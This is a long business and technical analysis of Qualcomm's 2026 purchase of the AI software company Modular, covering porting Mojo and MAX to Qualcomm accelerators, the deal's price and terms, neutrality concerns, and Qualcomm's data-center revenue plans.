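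But Triton has the same basic weakness as Mojo. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025) notes that its kernels still need tuning by hand and don't run equally well on every GPU. Software can try many tile sizes and keep the fastest, but this doesn't help if a chip needs a different method. Mojo gives programmers more direct control over the hardware, which should help experts get the most speed out of an unusual chip. They also have to handle more details themselves, and Godoy and colleagues found that Mojo still required fairly low-level programming.

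vLLM competes with MAX's server. It is open source and has a very large community: the July 2026 release of vLLM included work by 212 contributors, with separate improvements for Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips. Separate work of this kind is what Modular wants to avoid. Red Hat, which packages vLLM for businesses, also builds different versions for Nvidia and AMD, while Modular offers one package for both. In return, vLLM's users get many engineers who quickly add new models and fix problems, and Modular has to do most of this itself.

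A company that uses only Nvidia GPUs may have little reason to switch to Modular's software. The software is more useful to a company that wants to use chips from several makers, or to a chip maker without a large software team. Qualcomm already had its own software for the Cloud AI 100, so Modular could compare its work with that.

### What it takes to support a new chip

The engineering report on the Cloud AI 100 gives the clearest account of the work that remains. It describes months of work by engineers from both companies, although Reyes and colleagues begin by saying that developers must rewrite "none" of their software for a new accelerator. That claim is roughly true for someone who uses a finished model on MAX.

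They started with the compiler. LLVM already had a back end for Hexagon, so Mojo could produce machine code for the chip without a new one. A startup with a completely new instruction set would first have to write a back end, which can be a large project.

Next, the engineers connected MAX to Qualcomm's driver so that MAX could reserve memory, copy data and start kernels. The driver used a different format for a kernel's inputs than Mojo does, so the engineers wrote Mojo code that automatically generates the conversion for each kernel.

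The kernels were harder. A GPU automatically keeps recently used data in fast memory, but on the Cloud AI 100 the software has to copy each piece there and back. The chip's matrix circuit also needs its data in a special order, and rearranging the data takes time. The engineers found that it was faster to use the vector circuit instead for a single user, but that the matrix circuit was worth the extra step for larger groups of requests. A compiler can apply such a rule, but the engineers had to measure the chip to find it.

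GPT-2 was the first complete model to run on the Qualcomm chip. The first version was about 1.6 times slower than the existing PyTorch version. After three weeks of tuning, it was 6.7 times as fast as the PyTorch version and roughly eleven times as fast as the first version. Much of the gain came from merging operations and reducing the delay before each kernel starts. These delays take up a large share of GPT-2's running time because the model is so small, so a big model has much less to gain. The team also made a special variant of the model for the chip, a small exception to the idea of writing a model once.

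The next model was Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion weights. At two bytes each, the weights need about 60 gigabytes, but each of the four chips on a Cloud AI 100 Ultra card has only 32 gigabytes of memory. The engineers spread the model over all four chips, which required software to exchange partial results between them. These exchanges go through the server's main processor, and the team is still trying to reduce the delay.

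Gemma 4 ran about as fast as it did with the chip's existing software. This is a good result for a new system, but it doesn't give customers a reason to switch for speed alone. The card's slow memory limits any software to about nine passes per second through a model of this size. The team later converted the weights to about six bits each and added a small model that predicts three tokens ahead. Both changes help the card produce more tokens per second.

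Reyes and colleagues say in one place that adding Gemma 4 took "under six months" and in another that it took less than three, perhaps because they count from different starting points. Later additions were much quicker. A second version of Gemma 4, which uses 3.8 billion of its 26 billion weights for each token, took a couple of days to add because it could reuse most of the kernels.

Modular says its newest ports took less than a tenth of the usual engineering effort, but does not explain how it measured that baseline. The port to Google's TPU is a better test, because engineers from another company, HTEC, did most of the work. Modular says a few of them needed only a few months. Even at that speed, a chip maker needs people who know its hardware well, and they have to revise the kernels when the next chip has different memory or matrix circuits. The AI250, which has its computing chips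 under the memory, will probably need such revisions.

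## The purchase of Modular: price, terms and the promise of neutrality

Qualcomm bought the whole of Modular and completed the purchase about five weeks after the first press report. It could have used Modular's software without owning the company, either by paying Modular to support the AI200 or by finding outside engineers to do most of the work, as HTEC did for Google's TPU.

### From the first report to completion

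Late on 22 June 2026, US time, Bloomberg Law's *Qualcomm Is Said to Near Deal for AI Software Firm Modular* (2026) reported that the companies were in advanced talks on a deal worth about $4 billion and might announce it within weeks. Qualcomm (2026) announced the agreement on 24 June, a few hours before it presented its new sales targets to investors.

Qualcomm's shares fell 8% on 23 June (finanzen.at, *QUALCOMM Aktie*) and were down about another 4% the next morning (Rooprai and Varghese, *Qualcomm to buy startup Modular for $4 billion in AI software push*, 2026). After the investor event, they jumped 14% in evening trading (SiliconANGLE, *Qualcomm shares jump 14% on Modular acquisition, guidance upgrade*, 2026). Investors were also reacting to the $40 billion revenue target and the agreement with Meta, so the price movements are a poor guide to what they thought of Modular.

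The companies expected to complete the deal in the second half of 2026, subject to regulatory approval. They completed it on 28 July, 34 days after signing, and Qualcomm (2026) announced it the next day. Alphawave's sale, by comparison, had taken six months. US merger rules usually impose a 30-day wait on deals of this size, so American regulators probably had no serious objection.

### Why the deal has two prices

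Qualcomm paid in its own shares. In June it expected to issue up to 19.2 million of them, and their dollar value changed with the share price until the deal closed. Here is what the shares were worth on different dates:

| Date | Qualcomm share price | Shares for Modular | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June | $222 | 19.2 million | $4.3 billion |
| 23 June, the last close before the agreement | $204 | 19.2 million | $3.92 billion |
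| 28 July, completion | $172 | 18 million | $3.1 billion |
| Early September | $161 | 18 million | $2.9 billion |

The "nearly $4 billion" in most headlines is the value at the close on 23 June. The $3.1 billion comes from Qualcomm's quarterly filing and uses the closing price on the day of completion. The $172 in the table is $3.1 billion divided by 18 million shares, so it is slightly too high if Qualcomm also paid some cash. The September price comes from Amazon's warrant.

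The value fell by about $820 million between signing and completion. The lower share price accounts for roughly $610 million of that, and the smaller number of shares for the other $210 million. Qualcomm has not explained why it issued 18 million shares instead of 19.2 million. It may have held some back to issue to Modular's employees later.

If the companies had agreed on a fixed $3.92 billion, Qualcomm would have had to issue almost 23 million shares at July's price. Modular's owners therefore bore the loss when Qualcomm's share price fell, and they would have gained if it had risen.

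Qualcomm's shareholders gave up about 1.7% of their company, which had 1.05 billion shares just before completion. That 1.7% could end up costing them more than $4 billion if Qualcomm's business does well, so they did not get a discount of $820 million.

Paying in shares also saved cash. Qualcomm had $8.3 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June, and a $3.9 billion cash purchase would have used nearly half of it. In the nine months to the end of June, it spent $6.8 billion to buy back 42 million of its own shares, more than twice as many as it issued for Modular.

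### A high price for a small company

Modular had raised $380 million since its founding from GV (Alphabet's venture capital company), Greylock and others, including $250 million in September 2025 at a valuation of $1.6 billion. Nine months after that round, Qualcomm agreed to pay 2.5 times the valuation, although by completion the shares were worth only 1.9 times the valuation.

Neither company disclosed Modular's revenue when they announced the deal. Qualcomm paid nearly eight times annual revenue for Alphawave. At the same ratio, Modular's price would imply sales of about $400 million a year, which is hard to believe for a company with around 150 employees that had only just opened its cloud service. Qualcomm was paying mostly for the software's potential to help it sell chips.

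NAND Research called the price steep compared with the 2025 valuation, but thought it reasonable for a scarce asset "and the team behind it". Few other companies had comparable software to sell. Most of Modular's competitors in running AI models for customers, such as Fireworks AI and Baseten, build mainly on GPUs and Nvidia's software, according to ABI Research, so their software would have been of little use on the AI200.

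### How much of the price was for people

About 4 million of the 18 million shares went to some Modular executives, who must work for Qualcomm for four years to keep them. These shares were worth about $700 million at completion, or 23% of the price. Qualcomm did not name the executives in its filing, but the two founders, Chris Lattner and Tim Davis, are almost certainly among them.

Qualcomm will record part of the $700 million as pay and the rest as part of the purchase price. If it uses the same proportions as it did for Alphawave's executives, about $275 million would count as pay. The purchase price in its accounts would then be around $2.8 billion, although the deal itself would be the same.

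The deal also includes $300 million for Modular's employees, according to the June news report *Qualcomm Buys Buzzy Chip Startup Modular for Nearly $4 Billion*. That averages $2 million per employee, though the amounts probably vary a lot. If this money is separate from the executives' shares, the two total about $1 billion, nearly a third of the price at completion.

The $700 million is probably part of the payment for the executives' own stakes in Modular, not a bonus on top of it. Founders usually own a large part of their company, and Qualcomm seems to have made some of that payment depend on their staying. The condition still shows how much Qualcomm wanted to keep them, since sellers normally expect to be free to spend what they receive.

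The people were probably worth more to Qualcomm than the quarter or third of the price that these terms cover. Modular published the source code of Mojo and MAX, so competitors can read it, but they would struggle to hire a team that knows how to develop it. Peddie (2026) notes in *Qualcomm opens Mojo to challenge CUDA* that Modular's engineering leaders include Mostafa Hagog, who used to run the Nvidia teams behind cuDNN and CUTLASS. These are two of the kernel libraries that make CUDA hard to leave.

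### The founders' new jobs

Lattner, formerly Modular's chief executive, became Qualcomm's executive vice president of advanced AI software and platforms, a position that extends well beyond Modular. He had earlier been president of engineering and product at SiFive, which designs RISC-V processors, according to Qualcomm's *Chris Lattner*. Davis, formerly Modular's president, now runs Modular as its general manager and is also a senior vice president of Qualcomm, as Modular told users on its forum.

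In June the plan was for Modular to remain a separate unit "for the foreseeable future", with its headquarters in Los Altos, California. Giving the two founders different jobs fits that plan, because Lattner can work on software for Qualcomm's own chips while Davis looks after customers who use other chips.

The executives' four-year condition keeps Modular under the people who promised to support every chip maker, but it also makes much of their wealth depend on Qualcomm's share price. If Davis ever has to choose between a faster kernel for AMD and one for Qualcomm's AI250, he may have a personal reason to prefer the AI250.

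### Why Qualcomm wanted Modular, and why Modular sold

Qualcomm gave two main reasons for the purchase. The simpler one is that it wants its new AI chips to perform as well as possible from the day they go on sale. An accelerator may have only two or three years before newer ones replace it, so if customers have to wait six months for good kernels, the chip loses a sixth to a quarter of its useful life.

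Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, emphasized a second reason, that the industry was moving toward "disaggregated, multi-vendor architectures", which divide a job among different types of chips from different companies. For example, a customer might process prompts on Nvidia GPUs, which are good at arithmetic, and generate the answers on the AI250, which should have much more memory bandwidth. That customer would need software that runs well on both, and Qualcomm could sell to data centers that already have Nvidia chips.

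Jacob Bourne, an analyst at Emarketer, told Rooprai and Varghese he thought Qualcomm was betting that it would win a place in the data-center market with software that gets more inference out of its hardware.

Lattner said that Qualcomm would give Modular "the scale and platform reach" to pursue its mission faster. He also predicted a new era of open software development at Qualcomm, in a post reproduced in *Qualcomm Acquiring Modular* (Tsai, 2026). As an independent company, Modular needed help from chip makers and cloud companies whose own software it competed with. It also had to pay to support more and more types of chips. Qualcomm can cover that cost even if Modular's software makes little money.

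Yet a year earlier Lattner had told WIRED that he and Davis were working on a "structural" problem that had to be solved outside a big technology company. A large chip maker has to prioritize its own products, so it is a poor place to develop software that treats every chip equally. Lattner has not explained in these announcements why Qualcomm would be different.

### The objection to a chip maker owning Modular

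Modular's software was attractive partly because the company didn't sell chips. Customers could use it to compare Nvidia's and AMD's hardware without wondering whether the software favored one of them. Qualcomm, which now owns Modular, wants to sell those customers its own chips as an alternative to both. Constellation Research analyst Holger Mueller, quoted in the firm's *Qualcomm acquires Modular to add open software chops* (2026), thought the key question was whether Modular could keep running across platforms under Qualcomm.

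Other chip makers could respond by sharing less with Modular. To have good kernels ready when a chip launches, Modular's engineers need confidential documents and early samples months in advance. AMD might hesitate to give these to a Qualcomm subsidiary, because Qualcomm could learn about AMD's plans. If AMD refuses, Modular can't start until the chip is on sale, and customers who want to use the chip immediately will choose AMD's own software or vLLM.

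Customers have a different worry, which is that Qualcomm could favor its own chips while still supporting competitors' chips. Suppose MAX reaches 70% of a Qualcomm chip's theoretical speed but only 60% of a comparable AMD chip's, because Modular has assigned fewer engineers to AMD. The AMD chip would take 17% longer to do the same work. Modular could truthfully say that it supports both, and a customer might blame AMD's hardware for the slower result.

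Some Modular users raised these concerns on the day of the announcement. On Modular's forum, one wrote that "Qualcomm is not beholden to the promises Chris made" and asked for an independent foundation to control Mojo. He pointed to PyTorch, which started at Meta but now belongs to a foundation. Another user answered that developing a language takes money, and that Apple's Swift shows how a large company can support one. Both examples are valid, but Swift also illustrates the risk of being tied to one company, since many people still see it mainly as a language for Apple devices.

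In *Open Source even after Qualcomm takeover?*, Kausch also doubted Qualcomm's commitment, because the company had not been known for supporting open source and its Snapdragon X laptops still ran Linux poorly.

### Qualcomm's reasons to keep its promise

Qualcomm says Mojo, MAX and Modular Cloud will continue under their own names and with more money. In August Modular also promised to keep improving its software for other makers' chips, "including hardware that competes directly with Qualcomm Technologies' platforms". These are public statements, not contracts, so whether the promises are kept depends largely on whether Qualcomm benefits from keeping them.

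For now, Qualcomm benefits if Modular's software also works well on other companies' chips. Peddie argues that Qualcomm gains whenever developers stop depending on CUDA, because it can then compete on speed, price and electricity use. Few data centers use Qualcomm's chips so far. If Modular's software worked well only on those chips, hardly anyone would have a reason to learn Mojo, and Qualcomm would have spent $3.1 billion on software for a tiny market.

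This argument has two weaknesses. First, a customer who leaves Nvidia doesn't have to choose Qualcomm. In August the only non-Nvidia accelerators that Modular had fully tested for serving models were AMD's, so the software was helping one of Qualcomm's main competitors more than Qualcomm itself. Second, if Qualcomm's plan succeeds, with $15 billion of data-center revenue it would have much more to gain from favoring its own chips, so the promise of neutrality is most believable while Qualcomm is small in this market.

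### The licenses since July

Modular's licenses have become less restrictive since the sale, which particularly helps users of non-Nvidia chips. Under the previous terms, a company could use MAX on any number of Nvidia GPUs, but apparently had to contact Modular before using more than eight AMD or Apple devices in production. A typical AMD server holds eight GPUs, so a company reached the limit with its first server. A developer asked about this limit in May 2026, in *MojoLang and MAX Open Source & Licensing Clarification*.

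Modular removed the limit in August. Chip makers are therefore on more equal terms under Qualcomm than they were when Modular was independent. Modular probably used the limit to get larger customers to pay for a license. Qualcomm can give up that income because it hopes to earn much more from chips.

The release of the Mojo compiler is weaker evidence of Qualcomm's intentions, since Modular had already planned it. Modular had been moving in this direction since at least April 2025, when it simplified its license after users complained that the old one was confusing (Modular, *A New, Simpler License for MAX and Mojo*, 2025). Still, Qualcomm could have delayed or canceled the release and did neither.

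The Apache license also answers a question from the forum about how a company that earns billions from patents could be trusted with open software. The license gives users a permanent right to use any of a contributor's patents that the code necessarily relies on. Its definition of a contributor includes a contributing company's owner, so this right should cover Qualcomm's patents too. Users lose it only if they sue someone for patent infringement over the software. Qualcomm could publish future versions of Mojo under stricter terms, but it can't take back the versions it has already released.

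The Apache terms don't cover MAX's compiler and runtime, so competitors have less protection there.

### Who decides what goes into the software

Modular began accepting outside changes to the Mojo compiler in September, with version 1.1, well ahead of its end-of-year target. It also moved its internal list of compiler problems to a public site, according to Linuxiac's *Mojo 1.1 Programming Language Opens Its Compiler to External Contributions* (2026). An AMD engineer who finds that Mojo produces slow code for an AMD chip can now propose a fix, and others can see how Modular responds.

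Modular's employees still make the final decision. Peddie asks why Qualcomm didn't hand Mojo to the Khronos Group, an industry body that manages several shared programming standards. When Modular announced the compiler's release, it argued that small teams design better languages than committees do. That may be true, especially for a language that is changing quickly, but a foundation could let a small team design Mojo and still prevent Qualcomm from replacing that team.

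Modular plans an alliance, rather than a foundation, in which chip makers, cloud companies and others would help shape the software's future. It announced the idea in August and said on 22 October that the alliance would start "in the next few months". The companies have not yet said whether members will be able to overrule Qualcomm or only advise it, which matters more than the number of members to a competitor deciding whether to trust Modular.

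Outsiders also can't easily tell how Modular divides its engineers' time. Qualcomm has promised more investment, but Modular began with only about 150 employees, and since the sale it has been working on Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Google and Qualcomm chips at once. A slow decline in work on competitors' chips would first appear in speed tests, which customers can do themselves by running the same model with MAX and vLLM.

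### What other companies have done

No major partner is known to have left Modular because of the sale. AMD's appearance at the August conference is the best sign so far that partners will keep working with Modular, because AMD competes with Qualcomm in both PCs and data centers. NAND Research thought it showed that at least one large chip maker was willing to build on software Qualcomm owns. But speaking at a conference commits AMD to very little. Giving Modular early access to its next accelerators would be a much stronger sign of trust.

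Microsoft is helping Modular bring Mojo to Windows. This will be useful to developers, but Microsoft partners with Qualcomm in PCs and possibly in data centers, so it has less reason than AMD to worry about who owns Modular. The chief executive of d-Matrix, a startup that makes AI accelerators, also praised the partnership. A small chip maker may have little choice, since it can't afford to write all its own software.

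Modular's support for Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPU is weaker evidence of trust than it first appears. Modular did not mention any help from either company in its announcement, and anyone who can rent these chips can write software for them, even if their makers are not interested.

MiniMax, a Modular customer, seems satisfied. In October Modular offered MiniMax's new M3.1 Flash model the day it was released, which usually requires the developer to share the model in advance. But MiniMax doesn't sell chips, so it has no reason to see Qualcomm as a competitor. It mainly needs Modular to keep working well on the GPUs it uses now.

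Nvidia has the most to lose if Modular succeeds, but it can't easily block Modular's software. MAX runs on Nvidia's GPUs through the same driver that every customer installs, and blocking it would annoy Nvidia's own customers. Nvidia could instead decline to help Modular support new chips. Nvidia's own software would then be ready months before Modular's, though that might have happened even if Modular had stayed independent.

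## How the purchased parts fit together, and results so far

When Qualcomm announced the purchase of Modular, it described the aim as a "silicon-agnostic compute layer across devices, edge and data centers", meaning that developers could use the same software on all three, including on other makers' chips. That would connect Qualcomm's edge purchases with its data-center purchases, which otherwise have little to do with each other.

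### The purchases compared

This table shows how far Qualcomm had integrated each purchase by early December 2026. A dash means that Qualcomm's announcements don't clearly identify the leader.

| Purchase | Layer supplied | Payment | Current leader | State of integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | Software that maps models onto chips | About $3.1 billion, mostly shares | Tim Davis | Separate unit; MAX runs on an older Qualcomm accelerator but is not yet in production there |
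| Alphawave | Fast links, custom silicon | $2.3 billion, mostly shares | Tony Pialis | Part of the Dragonfly range |
| Ventana | CPU designs | Undisclosed | — | Team works on RISC-V and Oryon; no product named |
| Edge Impulse | Tools for small models | Undisclosed | — | Built into Arduino's App Lab and Qualcomm's AI On-Prem Appliance |
| Arduino | Developer boards | Undisclosed | — | Subsidiary; two boards use Dragonwing processors |
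| Augentix | Camera processors | Undisclosed | — | Older chips still in Qualcomm's catalog |
| Autotalks | Radio links between vehicles | Undisclosed | — | Part of Qualcomm's range for cars |
| MovianAI | AI researchers | Undisclosed | Hung Bui joined with the team | Part of Qualcomm's AI research |
| PickNik | Robot software | Undisclosed | — | Purchase still pending when announced in September |

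The people who sold Qualcomm the two largest companies it bought now have a lot of influence over its plans. Pialis runs the whole data-center business, and Modular's other founder, Chris Lattner, heads AI software across the company.

Edge Impulse is probably the best integrated of the smaller purchases. Besides the Arduino boards and the on-site appliance, Qualcomm plans to use Edge Impulse's tools to maintain AI models in cars, according to Dolphin Research's *QCOM (Trans)* (2026), a summary of Qualcomm's June investor event. Alphawave's technology will take longer to reach Qualcomm's own accelerators. Alphawave had worked for more than five years on silicon photonics, which builds optical parts into chips. Qualcomm plans to use it in the AI300 in 2028, so that the AI300 can send data to another rack as light without a separate conversion module.

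### What Qualcomm has spent

Qualcomm has disclosed about $6.5 billion of purchases: $2.3 billion for Alphawave, $3.1 billion for Modular and $1.1 billion for seven other businesses it bought in the nine months to June 2026. Alphawave and Modular account for 83% of the total. The Modular figure includes shares that its executives must stay four years to keep, but the Alphawave figure excludes $293 million of similar shares. Including those shares brings the total to about $6.8 billion.

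The total excludes Autotalks and MovianAI, which Qualcomm bought in fiscal 2025, and probably also excludes Edge Impulse. These were much smaller deals. Qualcomm spent $711 million in cash on acquisitions and other investments in the nine months to June 2025, so any cash it paid for these companies in that period was less than that.

Goodwill makes up $2.9 billion, or 87%, of the $3.4 billion that Qualcomm paid for Alphawave and the seven other businesses. Qualcomm assigned only $76 million of the goodwill from those seven to its data-center business. If that includes Ventana's goodwill, Ventana must have been cheap, but Qualcomm may have assigned Ventana's goodwill to its main chip business instead.

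Qualcomm can afford these deals. It spent $7.5 billion on research and development in the same nine months, more than it paid for all the companies it bought. The data-center plan depends on both its in-house engineering and the acquisitions.

### A factory camera that asks a server for help

A hypothetical factory shows which links in the chain Qualcomm can already supply. The factory has 50 cameras, each photographing two metal parts a second. A small model in or near each camera looks for cracks and estimates the chance that the part is sound. Parts with an estimate above 97% pass, and a machine removes those below 3%. The camera sends pictures of the remaining parts to a large model on a server, which can compare them with written inspection rules and explain its decisions.

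The cameras take 100 pictures a second. If the small model's confidence is low for one in 200, the server receives one picture every two seconds. At 200 kilobytes per picture, the factory sends 100 kilobytes a second instead of 20 megabytes.

| Step | Qualcomm product | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Take and clean up the picture | Augentix and Dragonwing camera chips | On sale |
| Train the small model | Edge Impulse | On sale |
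| Run the small model | Dragonwing IQ8, for example on an Arduino VENTUNO Q | On sale |
| Choose between the local model and the server | Software for routing requests | Announced; shown in a June demonstration |
| Send the hard cases | Wifi and 5G chips | On sale |
| Receive and prepare them on the server | C1000 CPU | Announced for 2028 |
| Run the large model | Cloud AI 100 Ultra | On sale |
| Run it faster | AI200 | Announced; selected customers can test it |
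| Run it much faster | AI250 | Announced; samples in mid-2027 |
| Manage the large model on the server | Qualcomm's existing accelerator software | On sale |
| Do the same with Modular's software | MAX for Qualcomm accelerators | Announced; not yet in production |
| Retrain the small model and update the cameras | Edge Impulse and Foundries.io | On sale |
| Compile both models with the same software | MAX for Qualcomm's edge NPUs | Absent |

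The factory could build this system now with another company's server CPU and Qualcomm's older accelerator, the Cloud AI 100 Ultra, but it would be slow. If the large model has 70 billion one-byte weights, that accelerator would need at least six seconds to generate a 50-token answer. The part would have moved on by then, so the factory would need a place to hold doubtful parts. The AI200 could generate the same answer in about half a second.

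The example also shows a weakness in the idea of selling one product line from edge to data center. The camera sends an ordinary picture to a web address, where an Nvidia GPU can respond just as well. A factory that buys Qualcomm's camera chips therefore has no technical reason to choose Qualcomm's accelerators. The factory also creates little demand for accelerators, because the server has to generate only 25 tokens a second on average. One AI200 card could serve four such factories, ignoring the time needed to process the pictures.

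Common software would give customers a better reason to use Qualcomm chips both in edge devices and in servers. Suppose a later edge processor can run a medium-sized model that resolves half of the hard cases inside the factory. With one software system, an engineer could compile the server's model for the new chip and test it there. Today she has to switch tools, convert the model again and check whether any of its operations behave differently.

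### Qualcomm's overlapping AI software

Before it bought Modular, Qualcomm had separate AI software for its edge chips and its data-center accelerators. On phones, PCs and Dragonwing devices, the AI Engine Direct library runs models on the CPU, GPU or NPU. AI Hub lets developers test models on real devices over the internet. The Cloud AI accelerators have their own compiler and serving tools. Edge Impulse added a fourth set of tools, with a compiler that turns small models into compact code for simple chips.

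| Software | Main use | Overlap with MAX |
|---|---|---|
| AI Engine Direct and AI Hub | Running existing models on phones, PCs and edge devices | Small now, large if MAX supports the NPUs |
| Cloud AI software | Running large models on Qualcomm's accelerators | Nearly complete |
| Edge Impulse | Collecting data, then training and shrinking small models | Small |

Edge Impulse and MAX overlap little because they target very different hardware. MAX's runtime, at up to 700 megabytes, is over a thousand times too big for a simple sensor chip. Qualcomm could still connect the two on larger devices, for example by training a model in Edge Impulse and compiling it with MAX for a Dragonwing processor.

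The duplication is more serious on the accelerators. Qualcomm told investors in June that, because of its work on the Cloud AI 100, its software could get new models running on its accelerators within 24 hours. Modular's engineers needed months to get their first large model working well on the same hardware, though later ones took days. A model that runs within a day may still run slowly, so the two figures aren't quite comparable. But a customer testing the AI200 in December 2026 would probably start with Qualcomm's existing software, because the last model Modular reported running on that chip was the tiny GPT-2.

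Dolphin Research describes Qualcomm's approach as a "dual-track strategy", in which Qualcomm continues to support existing standards such as Triton while developing a faster and easier platform with Modular for data centers and edge devices. Qualcomm has not given a date for moving customers from one to the other, nor has it announced a plan to merge MAX with Edge Impulse, AI Hub or AI Engine Direct.

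Keeping both systems is sensible for now, because HUMAIN and other customers already use the older software and Qualcomm can't ask them to wait for MAX. But it takes extra work, since engineers may have to tune the same operation twice for each of the AI200, AI250 and AI300. Customers also can't be sure which system Qualcomm will focus on in three years. Lattner's position gives him a chance to settle this. A good first step would be to share kernels between the two systems, so that an improvement for one also helps the other.

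Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, compared the Modular purchase to the arrival of Android or Linux, and Lattner described a future operating system that would spread work over many machines and support AI agents. Android succeeded partly because many competing phone makers adopted it. Modular would need similar support from competing chip makers, and it doesn't yet run on the NPUs in Qualcomm's own phone chips.

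### Data-center revenue and losses

Qualcomm did not report its data-center business separately in its quarterly accounts for fiscal 2026. It combined the results with those of a smaller unit that works for governments:

| Period | Combined revenue | Combined loss before tax |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 quarter | $54 million | $10 million |
| December 2025 and March 2026 quarters together | $188 million | $205 million |
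| June 2026 quarter | $165 million | $214 million |
| September 2026 quarter | About $125 million | — |

The September figure is an estimate, calculated by subtracting chip and patent-licensing revenue from Qualcomm's adjusted revenue. It suggests that sales fell after June, perhaps because Alphawave's income from licenses and engineering projects varies from quarter to quarter.

In the June 2026 quarter, Qualcomm's data-center revenue from equipment and services rose by $88 million from a year earlier, which the company attributed mainly to its purchase of Alphawave. Over nine months the rise was $182 million. Alphawave's sales averaged $77 million a quarter in 2024, so by June Qualcomm had mostly added an existing business and had not yet expanded it much.

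Most of the $214 million loss, however, probably came from Qualcomm's own work on accelerators and CPUs, since Alphawave was losing about $40 million a quarter before one-off items in early 2025. Qualcomm is paying for that work years before it brings in much revenue. The loss figure excludes share-based pay and the gradual write-down of acquired technology, so the full cost is higher. It also excludes Modular, because Qualcomm completed that purchase in July.

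Qualcomm's main chip business earned $2.2 billion before tax in the June quarter, about ten times the loss. The company can pay for the data-center plan for several years, although falling phone sales make that harder.

### The path to $5 billion

Qualcomm's target of $5 billion in data-center revenue for fiscal 2027 is about 17 times the $0.3 billion it expected for fiscal 2026. For the first quarter of that year, ending in December 2026, it forecast at least $650 million, about five times what the data-center and government units together brought in during the September quarter.

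Baburajan K reports that Qualcomm expects data-center revenue to rise every quarter and reach an annual rate of $7 billion, or about $1.75 billion a quarter, by the end of fiscal 2027. If quarterly revenue grew in equal steps from $650 million to that level, the year's total would be $4.8 billion. To reach $5 billion, Qualcomm would have to beat its first forecast slightly or grow faster in the middle of the year.

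The jump depends mainly on custom silicon. *Qualcomm (NASDAQ: QCOM) Faces Its First Real Data Center Test On February 2* (Prior, 2026) reports that Qualcomm began shipping AI processors for cloud data centers in October. The article doesn't name the chip, but it is probably one of the custom designs, because Qualcomm did not expect accelerator revenue to rise sharply until later in the fiscal year.

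Custom chips reduce Qualcomm's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products, but raise its operating margin, which also subtracts research and selling costs. In the June quarter, the main chip business had a gross margin of 48% and spent 22% of revenue on research and selling, which left an operating margin of 26%. A hypothetical custom chip might have a gross margin of only 42%. But if the customer had already done much of the design work, Qualcomm might spend only 10% of revenue on research and selling, which would leave an operating margin of 32%.

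The data-center target also accounts for most of Qualcomm's forecast growth outside phones. In July, Qualcomm forecast that its non-phone revenue, including data centers, would grow by more than 60% in fiscal 2027, up from 24% in fiscal 2026. That means about $8 billion of additional revenue, $4.7 billion of it from data centers. Revenue from cars and connected devices would still have to grow by about 26%, slightly faster than in fiscal 2026.

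EconoTimes notes that Qualcomm's forecast for its main chip business now includes data-center sales. Qualcomm will report its December-quarter results on 2 February 2027. If it reports them the same way, profits from phone and car chips could hide the data-center plan's losses from outsiders, unless Qualcomm publishes those losses separately.

### Analysts' doubts and Qualcomm's replies

Blanchard and Burke (2026), in *Qualcomm's Investor Day 2026*, warn that Qualcomm must break into a data center market where competition is fierce and other suppliers are already well established. They are otherwise optimistic. They think the shift from training to inference gives Qualcomm an opening, and that Modular could fill one of the most obvious gaps in its AI plans, the lack of an equivalent to CUDA. Their employer, Futurum, discloses that it has done research and advisory work for companies mentioned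 in the article.

In June, Qualcomm's managers replied to similar doubts by pointing out that companies besides Nvidia also ship inference chips. They said many customers already have to manage three to five software systems and would welcome one that covers them all. This argument is better support for using Modular's software than for buying Qualcomm's chips.

The small number of customers is a more immediate risk. Two large cloud companies account for most of the $5 billion, according to Prior, so a slowdown at either could make Qualcomm miss the target. Qualcomm says both relationships cover several generations of products. In November it counted two customers for links, three for custom silicon and accelerators, and Meta for CPUs. Amazon is in the first two groups, so the list contains at most five companies. Qualcomm already gets 44% of its total revenue from two customers, and its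 expansion into data centers may repeat that dependence instead of reducing it.

In June, an analyst also asked whether Qualcomm could get enough supplies. Qualcomm's managers said they had already secured the wafers and memory for the whole $5 billion, which removes one likely cause of delay.

Beyond fiscal 2027, much of the plan depends on products that customers can't yet test. Managers suggested that data-center revenue would be $5 billion to $10 billion in fiscal 2028 and $15 billion in fiscal 2029, when all four product lines should contribute. The AI300 and C1000 will arrive only in 2028, which leaves little time for a delay. Qualcomm said that hyperscalers had seen the C1000's specifications and were eager for the chip, and that it should still be ahead of its competitors in 2028. Nobody can check that comparison yet, because those competitors have not announced everything they will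 sell by then.

Another analyst worried about complexity, because Qualcomm's range could double to between 250 and 500 chip variants. Managers answered that phone makers already demand very low defect rates and that every phone chip must meet the same specification. This experience should help with manufacturing, but it helps less with keeping software fast on so many chips, which Qualcomm is relying on Modular to do.

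Investors have become more cautious since the summer. Qualcomm's shares recently closed at $165.68, about a third below their late-May peak, and returned almost nothing over twelve months, while the S&P 500 returned roughly 10%. The phone business explains part of this. But the price is also below where it was on the day Qualcomm completed the Modular purchase, even though the company has since announced the Amazon agreement and forecast a fivefold jump in data-center sales.
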